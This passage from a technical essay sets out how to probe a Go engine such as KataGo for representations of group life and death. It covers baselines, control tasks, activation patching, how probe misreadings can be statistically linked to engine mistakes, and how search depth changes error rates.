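The labels should also distinguish the player to move from the opponent, rather than Black from White. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that linear probes on Othello-GPT classified 74.5% of squares correctly when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", and 98.6% when they were "mine", "theirs" and "empty". Accuracy was lower with the first set because those labels didn't match the way the network stored the information.

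Averaging over a chain combines information from all its points even if the network has not, so the experiment should also try per-point probes. Suppose a long chain has its only two eyes at one end. If a per-point probe succeeds only near the eyes, the network may have detected them without representing that the stones farther away are alive too.

The remaining choice is how much of the area around a point the probe should read. In a layer with 256 channels, a three-way linear probe needs 768 weights to read one point and 6,912 to read a 3 by 3 area. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compared these two sizes on a network that plays Sokoban. Their probes predicted which way the network would later push a box off each square. Reading the larger area helped considerably when the input was the raw puzzle, but barely when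 it was the network's activations. This suggests that the network stored the plan for a square in its activations at that square.

The same comparison would work for Go, but only after undoing any channel shifts like those in Leela Zero. Otherwise, a wider area could help just by including the correct row.

### How good a score has to be

Most large groups in ordinary games are alive, so a probe can be right about most of them without having learned much. Interpreting its score therefore requires several comparisons.

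The probe's accuracy can be compared with that of the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. Random convolutions mix information from neighbouring points, which can make a concept easier to read before the network has learned anything. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes an early result in which a nonlinear probe misread 26.2% of Othello squares from an untrained network and 1.7% from the trained one. The probe therefore read almost three quarters of the squares correctly without the network being trained, though it did much better on the trained network.

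Simple rules of thumb can set a higher bar. Othello moves turn over opposing discs, so guessing each disc's colour from who placed it is often wrong, but it still gets about 80.4% of squares right. If a is the probe's accuracy and f the accuracy of the simple rule, the share of the remaining room that the probe gains is

(a − f) / (1 − f).

The linear probe with black and white labels scores (0.745 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about −0.30, because it was less accurate than a rule that ignores half the game. A nonlinear probe with the same labels classified 89.2% of squares correctly, which closes only 45% of the gap between that rule's accuracy and 100%.

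For Go, the rule could be a small classifier given the chain's length, its literal liberties, its distance from the edge, the move number and the numbers of friendly and opposing stones nearby. If this classifier got 90% of groups right, a probe with 95% accuracy would make half as many errors. Much of what looks like knowledge of life and death could be knowledge that a short chain among many opposing stones is usually in trouble.

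A control task tests how much the probe can memorise. Lovering and colleagues took this idea from Hewitt and Liang, and used shuffled Hex boards. In Go, one could randomly label every common chain shape "alive" or "dead" and keep that label wherever the shape occurs. A probe can then predict the labels on new boards only by memorising each shape's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Suppose a linear probe scores 93% on the real labels and 58% on the random ones, and a nonlinear probe scores 96% and 88%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 35 points and the nonlinear probe only 8, so the linear probe's 93% is better evidence of what the network represents.

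Pálsson and Björnsson also discuss an upper bound on probe accuracy, found by training a separate model to predict the concept directly from the input. If that model reached only 96%, a probe with 95% would be about as good as one could expect. They warn that training such a model may require about as much data as training the original network. For life and death, that would mean a very large number of solved positions.

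### Training on ordinary groups and testing on hard ones

The probe should learn from ordinary positions, where the network's judgment of a group almost always matches the group's true status. If the training set included many doomed rings labelled "dead", the probe might learn to detect the ring and output "dead" even when the network treated the group as safe. It would then correct the network's mistakes and be useless for predicting them. Training on ordinary positions rarely rewards such corrections. The hard positions, where the network is more likely to be wrong, belong in the test set.

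If the probe classifies a hard group as alive when the solver has proved that it is unsettled, either the network or the probe may be wrong. The network may be treating the group as safe, in which case the probe has read the network correctly. Or the network may represent the right status in a form that was absent from the probe's training data. *Where World Models Break* (2026) faces the same difficulty with networks that predict how a physical scene will change. Its probe was accurate on ordinary states, but this did not guarantee accuracy on the unusual predictions found by a search for failures, so the paper attributes the errors to the network and probe together.

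KataGo's ownership output partly solves this problem. If an unsettled group's owner is to move, the output should predict that the group will live, just as it would if the group were already safe, so one forecast can't separate alive from unsettled. One can run the network on the board twice, once with each player to move, and sort the two forecasts using the same table as for the solver. This gives the network's own classification of the group, which can be compared with both the probe and the proof.

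That verdict could also be the label for a second probe. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that a language model's activations contained both the answer it was going to give and the correct answer, even when these differed. Probes could use this to detect mistakes, though they did little better than chance in early layers and much better in later ones. If the same is true in Go, one probe could predict the group's real status and another the status the network will act on. Disagreement between the two would warn of a mistake.

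Patching can test whether the misreading affects play. For a linear probe that separates alive from unsettled, let s = w · h + b be the score for the chain's average activations h, with a positive score meaning alive. To move the score to −m, replace h with

h′ = h − (s + m) · w / ‖w‖².

Subtracting the same vector at every stone in the chain shifts the average by exactly this amount. Similar edits have worked in other game-playing networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Othello-GPT's internal board can also be edited along linear directions, and Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban network by changing its plans.

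If the edit makes the network much more likely to save the group, and a random edit of the same size doesn't, the network was probably acting on the false status the probe read. If the network would have saved the group without the edit, and the edit changes nothing, the probe was probably wrong about the network. If the edit changes nothing and the network still neglects the group, the cause of the mistake lies elsewhere, perhaps in a later layer or another part of the board.

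Edited activations can be unrealistic, so it would be worth repeating the test by copying the chain's activations from an almost identical board that the network evaluates correctly.

### Comparing misread and misplayed groups

A probe's accuracy alone can't show whether it predicts the engine's mistakes. Suppose the test set has 1,000 unsettled groups, each with its owner to move, and that the probe misreads 50 of them and the engine fails to save 40. The table shows two ways these errors could overlap.

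| Errors in common | Probe's reading | Groups | Engine's mistakes | Mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | wrong | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 25 | right | 950 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 2 | wrong | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| 2 | right | 950 | 38 | 4% |

If a probe is 95% accurate on 1,000 positions, it misreads 50 of them. Suppose the engine makes a mistake in 40 of the 1,000. If 25 positions have both errors, the engine is about thirty times as likely to make a mistake where the probe is wrong as where it is right. If only two have both, the engine is equally likely to make a mistake in either case. An overlap of two is expected when the errors are unrelated, since 50 × 40 / 1,000 = 2, and an overlap of seven or more would then occur less than once in 200 experiments.

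A large overlap could also occur simply because some groups are hard for both the probe and the engine. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 groups are hard, and the probe misreads 40 of these while the engine independently misplays 30. About 12 hard groups will be in both sets by chance. If the probe and the engine each make ten errors on the 900 easy groups, the totals are again 50 and 40. The engine now misplays 24% of the groups that the probe misreads and 2.9% of the others, although the misreadings don't cause any of the mistakes.

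The test should therefore compare groups of similar difficulty, such as those of about the same size that took the solver about the same number of nodes. The direction of the errors is also informative. If the network uses what the probe reads, it should play elsewhere both when the probe reads "alive", because the group seems safe, and when it reads "dead", because the group seems lost. The ownership forecast should distinguish these cases. The test should also include settled groups, because a probe that always output "unsettled" would otherwise look perfect.

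Even a probe that predicts mistakes well would be of limited practical use if simpler warning signs worked equally well. KataGo's ownership forecasts are often uncertain when a group is in trouble, so a useful probe should predict mistakes that those forecasts miss.

### What counts as a mistake

The engine can save or lose a group with one move only if the group is unsettled. A move should count as correct if the solver can prove that the group lives after it, even if the book gives a different move. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) similarly accepted any optimal move in endgame puzzles that an exact solver could solve. They averaged five runs because KataGo's choices can vary.

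The group's survival also has to decide the game, or an engine may reasonably give up the group for something larger. In the 22 original puzzles that Husna and Müller used, White wins by half a point with perfect play, so any real mistake by White loses the game. For life and death, one could adjust komi, the points White receives for moving second, so that the group's owner wins only by saving it.

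An engine may start with a forcing move, a threat that the opponent has to answer, without changing the group's status. Wang and colleagues marked such moves as inconclusive. The simplest way to handle them is to let the solver reply and continue until the engine either saves the group or makes a move after which the group can't live.

An experiment should record the policy head's top move, the most visited move after a fixed number of visits, and the predicted winner, because these can disagree. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) shows a case where AlphaZero's policy chose a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. The network made a mistake if mistakes are defined by the predicted winner, but not if they are defined by the policy's move.

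### How search changes the result

Wang and colleagues measured how much search KataGo needed in ten positions from games it had lost to an early version of the cyclic adversary. An expert on the team picked the last point in each game where KataGo could still have won, and chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. KataGo had played these games with 1,600 visits per move, so the selection guaranteed that it had made a mistake in all ten positions at that setting. A second test used six positions in which the adversary captured the ring only three moves after KataGo's last chance to win.

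| Visits | Correct, ten deciding positions | Correct, six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Surprisingly, 5,000 visits weren't enough for KataGo to find a capture three moves away in any of the six traps. The search spends most of its visits on moves that the network rates highly, so when the network confidently predicts that a ring is safe, the search may hardly examine the moves that capture it. KataGo still failed in the last of the six traps at 1 million visits, but not at 2.5 million.

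Longer traps are harder for KataGo to find. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself in 25 games it lost with 1,600 visits and 25 it lost with 10 million. The average was 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.4 at 10 million, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014). Six of the traps at 1,600 visits were only three moves long, while none at 10 million was shorter than five. In five other positions, from games KataGo lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

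A probe's success at predicting mistakes depends on the number of visits. Every row of the table used the same network, so a probe's reading of the starting position would be the same in each. A probe that flagged all ten deciding positions would have predicted ten mistakes correctly at 1,600 visits, but at most two at 500,000.

The probe might still help predict which mistakes remain after a search. One could play out the capturing sequence and apply the probe after every move to find when it first classifies the group as dead. If this happens after one move, a small search should be enough to correct the mistake. If the probe classifies the group as alive until the stones are about to be captured, the search has to go through almost the whole sequence before the network's evaluations improve. Comparing this delay, in moves, with the number of visits needed to correct the mistake would test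 the idea on positions Wang and colleagues have already published.

More search doesn't always help. Husna and Müller found a puzzle in which KataGo chose a winning move after a small search and switched to a losing one after a longer search. In another, it never settled on the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits. Testing an engine at a single visit count could therefore mislead us about which positions it can solve.

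### How often engines get life and death wrong

*TsuGO* provides the most direct error rates for KataGo. It tested an 18-block network with 200 visits per problem, once with the first move limited to four candidates near the solution and once with the whole board available. It also recorded whether the move that first led the search was correct, which roughly measures the network's accuracy without search.

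| Level of the problem | Four candidates, first leader correct | Four candidates, correct after 200 visits | Whole board, correct after 200 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy (15 to 11 kyu) | 97% | 97% | 49% |
| medium (about 3 kyu) | 62% | 75% | 46% |
| hard (5 to 6 dan, strong amateur) | 48% | 58% | 43% |

The whole-board figures probably understate how well KataGo reads life and death. It chose the right move in 97% of the easy problems when it had to play locally, but in only 49% when it didn't. The stones in these problems occupy a small part of the board, so an engine that chooses moves to win the whole game may play in a large open area elsewhere. The four-candidate test avoids this, but guessing would get 25% right. KataGo may also rate the correct move little higher than the others if the group doesn't affect who wins.

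Husna and Müller found a similar gain from a small search in their 22 original endgame puzzles. KataGo's strong network was right 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. A much weaker six-block network improved only from 40% to 43.6%, so search helps less when the network guides it poorly. These puzzles are about small amounts of territory, and their error rates don't carry over to life and death.

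Solving a problem by proof is a different task, because the search must cover every reply. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021) used ELF OpenGo's network to guide such a search. Without the method's improvements, it solved fewer of the 106 life-and-death problems than an older specialised program, which solved 11. ELF OpenGo had beaten professionals, so this result is better evidence of how hard it is to cover every reply than of how often the network would choose the wrong first move.

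Shih and colleagues give two clearer examples of a network's false judgment. Their solver used a small five-block network trained on life-and-death problems. In two problems where a player has to sacrifice stones and then recapture, the network gave the wrong side a value of 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one of them, search eventually moved the estimate to −0.95. Shih and colleagues suspect that such patterns were too rare in training. They didn't examine the activations, so we don't know whether an earlier layer had the right answer.

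No published study seems to link a Go engine's life-and-death mistakes to its activations. The problems in *TsuGO* would be a practical starting point because they have verified answers and KataGo gets many of them wrong. At the error rates above, 200 medium and 200 hard problems with four candidates would give about 134 mistakes to compare with a probe's outputs.
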